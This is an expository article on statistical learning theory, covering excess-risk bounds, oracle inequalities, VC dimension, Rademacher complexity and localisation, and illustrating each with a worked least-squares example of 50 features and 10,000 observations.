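# Bounds on Excess Risk: What Oracle Inequalities Must Be Given in Advance and What Can Be Computed from the Data

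## Excess risk, oracle inequalities and the inputs of a bound

An excess-risk bound is a guaranteed limit on how much worse a predictor learned from data will do on future cases than the best predictor available. Such bounds are part of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learning method can achieve from a finite sample. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the first general theory of these bounds, beginning in the 1970s. A typical bound is a formula in the sample size and a few other quantities, such as the richness of the set of candidate predictors and the noisiness of the responses. The formula gives a number only once all these quantities have values. Some of the values can come from the sample, and the rest have to come from assumptions.

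### Risk and its two reference points

The data are $n$ pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, each an input with its response. A predictor is a function $f$ from inputs to responses, and a loss $\ell(y,f(x))$ scores a single prediction. For numerical responses the usual choice is the squared loss $(y-f(x))^2$. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh pair, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

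$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y,f(X)),\qquad R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i,f(x_i)).$$

A learning method chooses a function from a class $F$, for instance all linear functions of some fixed features. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the member $\hat f$ of $F$ with the smallest empirical risk $R_n$.

The risk of $\hat f$ means little on its own, since part of it may be unavoidable. It needs a reference, and the literature uses two. One is the best predictor of all, $f^*$. Bach (2025), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, shows that one can find it input by input, and that under squared loss it is the regression function, the mean response at each input: $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$. Its risk is the variance that remains in $Y$ once the input is known. The other reference is the best predictor in the class, $f_F$. Bach measures excess risk from $f^*$; Koltchinskii (2006),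 in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, measures it from the best in $F$, as does van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*. The two versions differ by the approximation error:

$$\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f^*)}_{\text{excess over the best of all}}=\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_F)}_{\text{excess over the best in }F}+\underbrace{R(f_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

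The approximation error depends only on the class and the distribution, so more data does not reduce it. The excess over the best in $F$ is random because $\hat f$ is, and it typically falls as $n$ grows and rises as $F$ grows. Bach illustrates the trade-off by fitting polynomials of degree 0 to 14 to 20 noisy observations of a quadratic function. The training error falls as the degree increases, while the test error falls until the polynomials can follow the curve, then rises as the higher degrees begin to fit noise. A bound on the excess over the best in $F$ leaves out the approximation error, so it can be tiny for a poor predictor if $F$ contains no good one.

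There is a second choice to make, about where future inputs come from. In random design they are fresh draws from the distribution. In fixed design the training inputs count as given, and the error matters at those inputs only, with new responses. Under squared loss the excess risk over $f^*$ is then

$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)^2\ \text{ (fixed)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_X\big(\hat f(X)-f^*(X)\big)^2\ \text{ (random)}.$$

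Fixed design is natural for image denoising, where the inputs are pixel positions, and for time series. Elsewhere it is a simplification that usually makes the prediction error look smaller. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proved that for least squares, with noise independent of the inputs, the average prediction error at fresh inputs is never smaller than at the training inputs. But they also found that heavily regularised ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients towards zero, can have less variance at fresh inputs.

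### Exact and inexact oracle inequalities

An oracle, in this literature, is an imaginary statistician who knows the distribution and so chooses $f_F$ without looking at any data. An oracle inequality guarantees that the learned predictor does nearly as well. Lecué and Mendelson (2012), in *General nonexact oracle inequalities for classes with a subexponential envelope*, write the whole family in one line. With high probability,

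$$R(\hat f)\le(1+\epsilon)\,R(f_F)+r_n(F),$$

where the residual $r_n(F)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. The inequality is exact if $\epsilon=0$ and inexact if $\epsilon>0$.

Subtracting $R(f_F)$ from both sides of an exact inequality bounds the excess risk by $r_n(F)$. For an inexact inequality, the bound also includes $\epsilon R(f_F)$, and $R(f_F)$ includes the noise that no predictor can remove. With noise variance 1 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the inequality allows an excess risk of 0.1 at every sample size. Lecué and Mendelson add that under squared loss an exact inequality, unlike an inexact one, also controls how well $\hat f$ estimates $f^*$.

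In return, the inexact inequality allows a faster rate. For a finite class of $M$ bounded predictors and a bounded response, the residual in the inexact inequality for ERM is of order $\log M/(\epsilon n)$. For some classes of this type, no exact inequality for ERM can have a residual below a constant times $\sqrt{(\log M)/n}$. With $M=1{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the inexact residual is $0.0007/\epsilon$ and the exact one is 0.026. Nonnegative losses satisfy the moment condition behind the fast inexact rate with almost no further assumptions. Fast exact rates rely on the variance condition, which bounds the variance of a predictor's excess loss in terms of its excess risk and can fail.

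Some inexact inequalities are gentler, because the extra factor multiplies the approximation error alone. A classical one, which Mourtada quotes in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019), concerns least squares on $d$ features with truncated predictions $\hat g$:

$$\mathbb{E}R(\hat g)-R(f^*)\le 8\,\big(R(f_F)-R(f^*)\big)+C\max(\sigma^2,L^2)\,\frac{d(\log n+1)}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise variance, $L$ bounds the size of $f^*$, and $C$ is a universal constant. If $f^*$ lies in $F$, the approximation error is zero and the factor 8 has no effect. If the approximation error is 0.1, the right-hand side stays above 0.8 however large the sample, while an exact inequality would give a bound on the excess over $f^*$ that falls towards 0.1.

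### The optimism identity

For squared loss and fixed design, a few lines of algebra show where the difficulty of all such bounds lies. Write each response as $y_i=f^*(x_i)+w_i$, where the noise $w_i$ has mean zero. Then

$$(y_i-\hat f(x_i))^2=w_i^2-2w_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)+\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)^2.$$

Since $w_i^2=(y_i-f^*(x_i))^2$, averaging over $i$ and rearranging gives

$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2=\big[R_n(\hat f)-R_n(f^*)\big]+2\,\mathrm{Opt}(\hat f),\qquad \mathrm{Opt}(\hat f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big).$$

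In words, the excess risk equals the empirical excess risk plus twice the optimism. This identity holds for any predictor and any data set, and *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (Wainwright, 2025) starts from it. Optimism is large when $\hat f$ lies above $f^*$ where the noise was positive and below it where the noise was negative, that is, when the training procedure has fitted the noise. Rosset and Tibshirani use "optimism" for the whole expected gap between test and training error, $\frac2n\sum_i\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat f(x_i))$, which is twice the expected value of $\mathrm{Opt}$ here.

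Now suppose that $f^*$ belongs to $F$ and that $\hat f$ is the ERM. Then $\hat f$ fits the sample at least as well as $f^*$ does, the bracket is zero or negative, and dropping it leaves the basic inequality:

$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2\le 2\,\mathrm{Opt}(\hat f).$$

The unknown deviation $\hat f-f^*$ now appears on both sides, squared on the left and multiplied by noise on the right. If the deviation is small, the right-hand side is small too, which forces the deviation to be smaller still. Much of the later theory uses this feedback.

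Van der Laan proves a version that needs neither squared loss nor $f^*\in F$. For any loss, the ERM satisfies

$$R(\hat f)-R(f_F)\le\big[R_n(f_F)-R_n(\hat f)\big]-\big[R(f_F)-R(\hat f)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of $\hat f$ over $f_F$ on the sample minus its true advantage. For squared loss and fixed design it reduces to $\frac2n\sum_i w_i(\hat f(x_i)-f_F(x_i))$, which again depends on the noise $w_i$.

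We cannot observe the noise $w_i$, because computing it would require $f^*$, the function we are trying to learn. The optimism is also not an average of independent terms, because $\hat f$ depends on every $w_i$. An excess-risk bound controls the optimism, or its counterpart for another loss, despite these difficulties. The classical approach takes the worst case over $F$ and uses the Rademacher average, which measures how well the class can match random signs. Wainwright's wild refitting retrains the predictor on responses altered by random signs and measures how far it follows those changes.

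### A running example with a known answer

A case where the exact answer is known shows how loose a bound is. The example here has $n=10{,}000$ fixed inputs and $d=50$ features, $F$ is the set of all linear combinations of the features, and $f^*$ belongs to $F$. The noise is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma=1$. The design is balanced, which means that the features are uncorrelated with equal scale and that every response has the same weight, $d/n$, in its own fitted value. For example, the inputs could form 50 groups of 200, with one feature per group, in which case least squares predicts each group's average response.

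The vector of least-squares fitted values is $\Pi y$, where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the 50-dimensional space that the features span. Since $f^*$ is already in that space, the projection leaves it alone, and the deviation from $f^*$ is the projected noise $\Pi w$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\,w^\top\Pi w=\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Pi)}{n}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}=\frac{50}{10{,}000}=0.005.$$

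This is an equality. Bach's proof uses only independent noise of constant variance, so neither the Gaussian assumption nor the balance matters yet. In the grouped version one can check the equality by hand, because an average of 200 responses with variance 1 has variance $1/200$.

The optimism is also $w^\top\Pi w/n$, with mean 0.005, and the empirical excess risk is its negative. The identity therefore becomes $-0.005+2\times0.005=0.005$. The basic inequality discards the negative term and gives 0.01, twice the expected excess risk. The expected training error is 0.995 and the expected test error is 1.005. Across samples, $w^\top\Pi w$ follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, so the excess risk has a standard deviation of 0.001 and falls between 0.003 and 0.007 in most samples.

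Bach proves that, for fixed design with Gaussian noise, no other method has a worst-case excess risk below 0.005 over all possible coefficients. In random design with Gaussian inputs, the expected excess risk of least squares is $\sigma^2d/(n-d-1)$, which here is 0.00503. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) contains a three-line proof. Mourtada shows that no distribution of inputs allows a worst-case risk below $\sigma^2d/(n-d+1)$, so Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest. With 5,000 features instead of 50, the choice of design would matter a great deal, since the fixed-design risk would be 0.5 and the Gaussian random-design risk about 1.0.

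### Four kinds of input

The figure of 0.005 rests on four kinds of fact, and any other bound draws on some mixture of the same four.

The most obvious inputs are facts about the class. Here they are $d=50$ and the assumption that $f^*$ lies in $F$, which strictly is a fact about both the class and the distribution. For richer classes, an a priori complexity measure replaces $d$, and many theorems also require $F$ to be convex.

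The example uses few facts about the distribution because its inputs are fixed. Such facts matter much more in random design. Mourtada shows that if the inputs fall on some hyperplane with positive probability, the worst-case risk over all linear functions is infinite. This is because all $n$ training inputs may land on the hyperplane, and the sample then carries no information about one direction of the coefficient vector. Boundedness of the response and the variance condition are also facts about the distribution.

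The noise is formally part of the distribution too, but it is treated separately here because the optimism is built from it. The example assumes independent noise with constant variance and uses the value $\sigma=1$. Wainwright's theorems allow heavy tails and a variance that differs from point to point. They assume that the noise is independent and symmetrically distributed, though without symmetry they still hold with a larger constant.

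Finally, a bound depends on the training procedure. The calculation above relies on least squares being a projection, and the basic inequality relies on $\hat f$ minimising the empirical risk. A procedure that stops short of the minimum adds an optimisation error, which Bach keeps as a separate term. Wainwright requires a kind of stability, where the fitted values change in a controlled way when the responses change, and black-box access, which is the ability to rerun the procedure on new responses without knowing how it works.

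We can sometimes estimate one of these inputs from the sample. In the example, the residual sum of squares divided by $n-d$ is an unbiased estimate of $\sigma^2$, so we don't need to know $\sigma$ in advance. But the estimate relies on $d$ and on $f^*\in F$, so an assumption about the class replaces the one about the noise. If $f^*$ lies outside the class, the residuals contain the approximation error as well as the noise, and the estimate is too high.

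### Bounds that explain a rate and bounds that return a number

One use of a bound is to explain a rate, meaning how fast the error falls with $n$ and how it grows with the class. Unspecified constants are harmless for this purpose. Van der Laan notes that a statement of the form "the excess risk is of order $\varepsilon_n$ in probability" leaves open both the constant and the sample size from which it holds, and that this sample size may be arbitrarily large. Finite-sample bounds are stronger because they hold for every $n$ with a stated probability. Many of them, including the inequality with the factor 8, still contain a universal constant whose value nobody has written down.

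The other job is to give a number for a particular predictor, which requires explicit constants and inputs one can obtain. Bach's bound for ridge regression has explicit constants. For a well-chosen amount of shrinkage, the expected excess risk in fixed design is at most $\sigma\|\theta_*\|\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/n}$, where $\theta_*$ is the true coefficient vector and $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $\varphi(x_i)\varphi(x_i)^\top$ over the feature vectors $\varphi(x_i)$. But $\sigma$ and $\|\theta_*\|$ are usually unknown, and the right amount of shrinkage depends on both. In the running example with $\|\theta_*\|=1$, the bound is 0.071, about eight times the exact excess risk of that ridge predictor, 0.0087. The bound still correctly explains why ridge regression can work in high dimension.

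Koltchinskii similarly distinguishes distribution-dependent bounds from data-dependent ones, which replace properties of the unknown distribution with versions computed from the sample. These data-dependent bounds still require explicit knowledge of $F$. Wainwright goes further and wants an explicit guarantee for the risk of this particular $\hat f$ with its training data held fixed, whereas cross-validation and several of its relatives target the average over training sets. In the running example, the average is 0.005, but a given sample may have produced 0.003 or 0.007. Wainwright also wants the method to tolerate uneven noise, use only black-box access and retrain the model very few times, which matters when the model is a deep neural network and each training run takes a lot of computation.

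## Bounds from the size of the whole class, 1971 to 2002

### Why the training error of a selected predictor is too low

For a predictor chosen before anyone sees the data, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the risk: $\mathbb{E}R_n(f)=R(f)$. This fails for ERM, which picks $\hat f$ for its small training error, because a small training error is partly luck. Since $\hat f$ fits the sample at least as well as $f_F$, we have

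$$\mathbb{E}R_n(\hat f)\le \mathbb{E}R_n(f_F)=R(f_F)\le \mathbb{E}R(\hat f).$$

*Model Selection and Error Estimation* (Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, 2002) uses the first two steps of this chain in its proofs. On average, the training error of $\hat f$ is below the best risk in the class, and its true risk is above it. The gap between the training error and the true risk can be large. If 1,000 classifiers guess labels by independent coin flips, each has a risk of 0.5, but the lowest training error among them on a sample of 100 cases will be about 0.34.

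The classical repair is to control the gap between risk and training error for all members of $F$ at once. However $\hat f$ depends on the data, it is still a member of $F$, so its own gap cannot exceed the largest one. Write $\Delta_n(F)=\sup_{f\in F}|R_n(f)-R(f)|$ for this largest deviation. Regrouping the terms of van der Laan's inequality for the ERM gives

$$R(\hat f)-R(f_F)\le\big[R(\hat f)-R_n(\hat f)\big]+\big[R_n(f_F)-R(f_F)\big]\le 2\Delta_n(F).$$

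Koltchinskii, in the 2006 paper on local complexities, credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with building their bounds on the limit of $2\Delta_n(F)$.

For a single fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded variables, limits the chance of a deviation above $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For a class of $M$ predictors, adding up the $M$ failure probabilities gives $\Delta_n(F)\le\sqrt{\log(2M/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $M=1{,}000$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.023. If $F$ is infinite, the sum is infinite and the argument gives no bound.

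### Counting patterns: the VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, found a way round this for classifiers, whose loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. They had drafted the result in 1966 and announced it in 1968. Even an infinite class can produce at most $2^n$ patterns of labels on $n$ points. Their growth function $m(n)$ is the largest number of patterns that members of $F$ can produce on any $n$ points. It is $n+1$ for rules of the form "$x\le a$" on a line and $2^n$ for the indicators of all open subsets of an interval. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that either $m(n)=2^n$ for every $n$ or $m(n)$ grows no faster than a power of $n$.

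The VC dimension $V$ is the largest number of points on which members of $F$ produce all possible patterns. It is 1 for the rules on a line, and $d$ for linear classifiers without an intercept on $d$ linearly independent features. If $V$ is finite, then $m(n)\le(en/V)^V$ for all $n\ge V$.

The risk $R(f)$ still depends on the whole distribution, so counting patterns on the sample is not enough. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore imagined a second sample of the same size. If some $f$ has a risk that differs by more than $\varepsilon$ from its error on the first sample, its error on the second sample is probably close to its risk. With probability at least one half, then, its errors on the two samples differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$. This comparison involves only $2n$ points, on which there are at most $m(2n)$ patterns. Shuffling the points at random between the two halves leaves their distribution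 unchanged, and for any single pattern the chance of such an uneven split is at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2n/8}$. Adding up over the patterns gives, for $n\ge2/\varepsilon^2$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\Delta_n(F)>\varepsilon\big)\le 4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2n/8}.$$

The deviation is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{V\log n/n}$. For linear classifiers on the 50 features of the running example, with $n=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the inequality gives $\Delta_n(F)\le0.53$. The excess-risk bound is twice that, 1.06, which is useless because no classifier has a risk above 1. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, quote a version without the logarithm, where the deviation is at most a constant times $\sqrt{V/n}$ at a fixed confidence level. They don't specify the constant, but if it were 1, the bound on the deviation would be 0.07.

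The user must supply $V$, which has to be derived from the definition of $F$, not from the data. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* (2001), points out that for some classes of neural networks only an upper bound on $V$ is available. The same paper gives two further reasons why VC bounds are usually pessimistic. Their constants are not the best possible, and they hold for every distribution, including the worst one. Suppose that in the grouped version of the running example almost all future inputs fall into 5 of the 50 groups. The labels that a classifier gives to the other 45 groups then hardly matter, so the learning problem is close to one of dimension 5, although the VC dimension is still 50.

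The rate cannot improve without further assumptions. Koltchinskii quotes a result by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi that for any learning method there is a distribution under which the expected excess risk over the best classifier in $F$ is at least a small constant times $\sqrt{L_0(V-1)/n}$, where $L_0$ is that classifier's risk. The VC bound is therefore loose mainly for distributions easier than the worst.

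Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that, for a particular distribution, the largest deviation tends to zero in probability if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of patterns on the sample, divided by $n$, tends to zero. Checking this condition requires knowing the distribution.

### Covering numbers and the entropy integral

When predictions are real numbers, members of $F$ can usually produce infinitely many patterns even on one point. The remedy is to treat predictors as equal if they are close. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to contain the class, where the distance between two predictors is the root mean square difference between their predictions on the sample. Its logarithm is the entropy of the class at scale $\varepsilon$.

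One could fix a single $\varepsilon$ and apply the finite-class bound to the centres of the balls, which gives a deviation of order $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)/n}$. The entropy integral, due to the probabilist Richard Dudley, does better by using all scales together. It approximates each function by a sequence of ever closer centres and bounds the corrections from one centre to the next. At fine scales there are many corrections, but each is small. For losses between 0 and 1 the result is

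$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_n(F)\le\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon\Big),$$

where $C$ is a universal constant and $N(\varepsilon)$ counts balls covering the loss functions $(x,y)\mapsto\ell(y,f(x))$ of members of $F$.

If $N(\varepsilon)\le(A/\varepsilon)^V$, the integral is of order $\sqrt V$ for fixed $A$ and the deviation is of order $\sqrt{V/n}$. David Haussler proved that classes of VC dimension $V$ have covering numbers of this form, and Bartlett and Mendelson use this to remove the logarithm from the VC bound. Richer classes have $\log N(\varepsilon)$ of order $\varepsilon^{-p}$, where $p$ is called the entropy exponent. For $p<2$ the integral is finite and the deviation is of order $1/\sqrt n$. For $p>2$ the integral diverges, and stopping it at a suitable scale gives a deviation of order $n^{-1/p}$. For example, functions on a $k$-dimensional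 cube whose slopes are at most 1 have $p=k$. At $n=10{,}000$, the rate is $1/\sqrt n=0.01$ with one input and $n^{-1/5}\approx0.16$ with five.

In principle one could compute the covering numbers of a class on a given sample, but in practice $A$ and $V$, or the exponent $p$, come from a theorem about the class. Using the exponent for functions of bounded slope requires assuming a specific bound on the slopes.

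### The Rademacher average

The second imaginary sample has another use. Koltchinskii, Bartlett and their co-authors kept the random exchange of points between the two samples and dropped the counting of patterns. Let $\ell_i(f)$ be the loss of $f$ on the $i$th observation, $\ell_i'(f)$ its loss on the $i$th observation of the second sample, and $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. Then

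$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\big(R(f)-R_n(f)\big)&\le\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell_i'(f)-\ell_i(f)\big)\\&=\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(\ell_i'(f)-\ell_i(f)\big)\\&\le2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\ell_i(f)=:2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n.\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $R(f)$ is the expected error on the second sample, and the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. The second holds because swapping an observation with its counterpart leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The third follows from splitting the supremum in two, since $-\sigma_i$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_i$. Probabilists call this argument symmetrisation.

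$\mathrm{Rad}_n$ is the Rademacher average of the losses. It is large if, for most draws of the signs, $F$ contains a predictor whose losses correlate with the signs. Bartlett and Mendelson define it with a factor $2/n$ and absolute values, and the formulas here convert their results to the convention above. For the version with absolute values, Koltchinskii also proves a reverse inequality: up to a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, the expected largest deviation is at least half the Rademacher average. The bound is therefore loose by at most a factor of about four for the actual distribution, up to the same term.

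### Computing it from the sample

The empirical Rademacher average $\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n$ is the same quantity with the data held fixed and the expectation taken over the signs alone. When the losses lie between 0 and 1, changing one observation changes it by at most $1/n$. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function of independent variables is likely to be close to its mean if no single variable has much influence on it. It follows that $\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n$ differs from $\mathrm{Rad}_n$ by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Koltchinskii, like Bartlett and Mendelson, proves a similar bound for a single draw of the signs, with a smaller exponent. At $n=10{,}000$, the value from one draw is more than 0.025 below $\mathrm{Rad}_n$ with probability less than 5%.

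The largest deviation concentrates in the same way. Putting the pieces together, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The right side contains neither the VC dimension nor any property of the distribution. The bound assumes only that the observations are independent and the losses are bounded. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ the last term is 0.041. Bounding the excess risk of the ERM over $f_F$ requires one more application of Hoeffding's inequality, to $f_F$ alone. Bartlett and Mendelson show that the complexity term is never much larger than the VC term and can be much smaller, because only the VC dimension of the class on the sample points matters.

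For classification, the complexity can be computed by training on altered labels. One flips the label of every observation whose random sign is $+1$ and finds the member of $F$ with the smallest training error on the altered data. The supremum equals the share of flipped labels minus this error. If $F$ can fit every relabelling perfectly, the complexity is about one half, and doubling it gives a useless bound of 1. Bartlett and colleagues also give a version without random signs, the maximal discrepancy, which flips the first half of the labels instead. If the best classifier in $F$ still gets 40% of the altered labels wrong, the discrepancy is $1-2\times0.4=0.2$, which is added to the training error. These researchers all wanted such quantities mainly as penalties for choosing between classes.

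This removes the need to know the distribution, but the class $F$ must still be known because the supremum is taken over it. Bartlett and Mendelson remark that this optimisation is "hard for interesting function classes". If a training routine stops at a poor fit to the flipped labels, the computed complexity is too small and the bound can be false. Koltchinskii acknowledges that the solution is often only approximate, with unknown accuracy, and proposes taking the supremum over a finite pool of functions generated by an iterative search. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if the routine minimises exactly over some smaller subset of $F$, since the bound then applies to that subset. But the routine must search the same subset on the original and the altered labels, and nothing in the data guarantees that.

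Bartlett and Mendelson avoid the optimisation by bounding the complexity of a large class in terms of the complexity of the simpler classes from which it is built. Taking all weighted averages of the functions in a class, as voting methods do, leaves the Rademacher average unchanged. Applying a fixed function of bounded slope multiplies it by at most a constant. These rules are useful for decision trees, neural networks and kernel methods, but they require an explicit description of how $F$ is constructed. Some such input is unavoidable, since, as Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi stress, generalisation is possible only when one adds specific knowledge to the data.

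### The $1/\sqrt n$ barrier

The running example shows how much a complexity taken over the whole class can lose even when one computes it exactly. Here the inputs are fixed and the loss is squared, so by the basic inequality the relevant quantity is the optimism, and the actual noise $w_i$ takes the place of the random signs. Over all linear functions the supremum of $\frac1n\sum_iw_if(x_i)$ is infinite, because one can scale $f$ up without limit. So the class needs a restriction, and we take the unit ball of linear functions with $\|f\|_n\le1$, with $f^*$ well inside it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

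$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|f\|_n\le1}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nw_if(x_i)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\Pi w\|}{\sqrt n}\approx\sqrt{\frac dn}=\sqrt{\frac{50}{10{,}000}}=0.071.$$

Subtracting $f^*$ inside the sum does not change the expectation, because the noise has mean zero. The basic inequality therefore bounds the expected excess risk by twice the complexity, 0.14, while the true value is 0.005. Bounding the same complexity by the entropy integral, with the constant 12 from a standard proof, would give about 1.2. Increasing the ball's radius to 10 raises the exact complexity to 0.71, although the predictor and its error stay the same. The bound therefore needs the radius as an input, which the unrestricted calculation did not.

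The slow rate is not peculiar to this example. Bartlett and colleagues use Khinchine's inequality, which gives $\mathbb{E}|\sum_i\sigma_ia_i|\ge\sqrt{\sum_ia_i^2/2}$ for any fixed numbers $a_i$. Take any two predictors $f$ and $g$ in $F$. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their distance, and the average has mean zero here, so

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n\ge\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(\ell_i(f)-\ell_i(g)\big)\Big|\ge\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\Delta_{fg}}{\sqrt n},$$

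where $\Delta_{fg}$ is the root mean square difference between the losses of $f$ and $g$ on the sample. If the class contains two predictors with clearly different losses, its complexity cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, however simple the class is otherwise. With one feature instead of 50, the noise complexity of the unit ball is about 0.008 and the true error is 0.0001. Quadrupling the sample halves the first and divides the second by four.

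The exception is a class where all the losses are small. Bartlett and colleagues prove a bound for this case whose remainder falls like $1/n$, but the bound multiplies the complexity by 128 and adds $13{,}096/n$, which exceeds 1 at $n=10{,}000$.

Part of the loss comes from the step that bounds the excess risk by $2\Delta_n(F)$. The training error of any single predictor fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$. In the running example, the training error of $f^*$ has a standard deviation of 0.014 across samples. But $\hat f$ and $f^*$ make nearly the same predictions on the same noisy responses, so their training errors rise and fall together, and the fluctuation cancels in the difference. Bounding the two deviations separately ignores this cancellation. For some classes and distributions there is little cancellation, and ERM then has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, as the lower bounds of Lecué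 and Mendelson for finite classes show.

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, attribute the looseness of these bounds to the global supremum. A learning algorithm is likely to pick a function with small error, so it uses only a small part of $F$, while the Rademacher average covers the whole class. In the running example, the predictor that attains the supremum is at distance 1 from zero, but $\hat f$ is typically only $\sqrt{0.005}=0.071$ from $f^*$. The supremum of the noise term over the linear functions within 0.071 of $f^*$ is $0.071\times0.071=0.005$, which is the true error, and local Rademacher averages exploit this.

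## Localisation and the variance condition, 1999 to 2005

A supremum over a small ball around $f^*$ bounds the error of $\hat f$ only if $\hat f$ lies in that ball, and nobody knows in advance whether it does. Between 1999 and 2005, several statisticians showed how to prove that it does from one extra assumption, that a predictor whose risk is close to the smallest possible also has nearly the same loss as the best predictor on most observations.

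### Why near-optimal predictors are easy to compare

For $f$ in $F$, write $\mathcal E(f)=R(f)-R(f_F)$ for the excess risk over the best predictor in the class, and

$$g_f(x,y)=\ell(y,f(x))-\ell(y,f_F(x))$$

for the excess loss on a single observation. The mean of $g_f$ is $\mathcal E(f)$, and its sample average is $R_n(f)-R_n(f_F)$. ERM prefers $f$ to $f_F$ only if this average is zero or negative, so the average has to fall short of its mean by at least $\mathcal E(f)$. For a fixed $f$, Bernstein's inequality, which refines Hoeffding's by using the variance, limits the shortfall to about $\sqrt{2x\,\mathrm{Var}(g_f)/n}$, except with probability $e^{-x}$. There is a further term of order $x/n$, left out here.

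Suppose now that the variance of $g_f$ is at most $B$ times its mean. If ERM prefers $f$, then

$$\mathcal E(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2xB\,\mathcal E(f)}{n}},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathcal E(f)\le\frac{2Bx}{n}.$$

The square root disappears because $\mathcal E(f)$ appears on both sides of the inequality. For a class of $M$ predictors, $x=\log(M/\delta)$. With $M=1{,}000$, $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $B=1$, the bound is 0.002, compared with 0.046 from the argument through the largest deviation.

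The assumption used here is the variance condition:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_f)\le B\,\mathcal E(f)\quad\text{for every } f\in F.$$

Massart (2000), in *Some Applications of Concentration Inequalities to Statistics*, stated the variance condition using a distance $d$, requiring that the variance be at most $d^2(f,f^*)$ and that this be at most a constant times the excess risk relative to the best of all predictors. Ohn and Kim, in *Toward fast rates*, a tutorial on localisation, allow a power $\mathcal E(f)^\kappa$ of the excess risk in the upper bound, with $0<\kappa\le1$. The same algebra gives a rate of $n^{-1/(2-\kappa)}$, which moves from $1/\sqrt n$ towards $1/n$ as $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1.

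In the running example, the excess loss over $f^*$ at input $x_i$ is $(f-f^*)^2-2w_i(f-f^*)$. Its variance is $4\sigma^2(f-f^*)^2$. The average of this variance over the inputs is $4\sigma^2$ times the excess risk, so the condition holds with $B=4$. For a fixed predictor at distance 0.071 from $f^*$, the standard deviation of the excess loss is 0.14 per observation and 0.0014 for the average of 10,000 observations. The second figure is a tenth of the fluctuation in the training error of $f^*$.

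### Squared loss over a convex class

For squared loss the condition follows from boundedness and convexity. Suppose that the responses and all predictions lie in $[-M,M]$. The excess loss factorises:

$$g_f=(f-f_F)(f+f_F-2y).$$

The second factor is at most $4M$ in size, so $\mathrm{Var}(g_f)\le16M^2\,\mathbb E(f-f_F)^2$.

It remains to compare $\mathbb E(f-f_F)^2$ with the excess risk. Expanding the squares gives

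$$\mathcal E(f)=\mathbb E(f-f_F)^2+2\,\mathbb E\big[(f_F-Y)(f-f_F)\big].$$

If $F$ is convex, it contains the line segment from $f_F$ to $f$. The risk cannot initially fall along this segment, because $f_F$ minimises the risk over $F$. The last term is the initial slope of the risk along the segment, so it is zero or positive. Hence $\mathbb E(f-f_F)^2\le\mathcal E(f)$, and the variance condition holds with $B=16M^2$.

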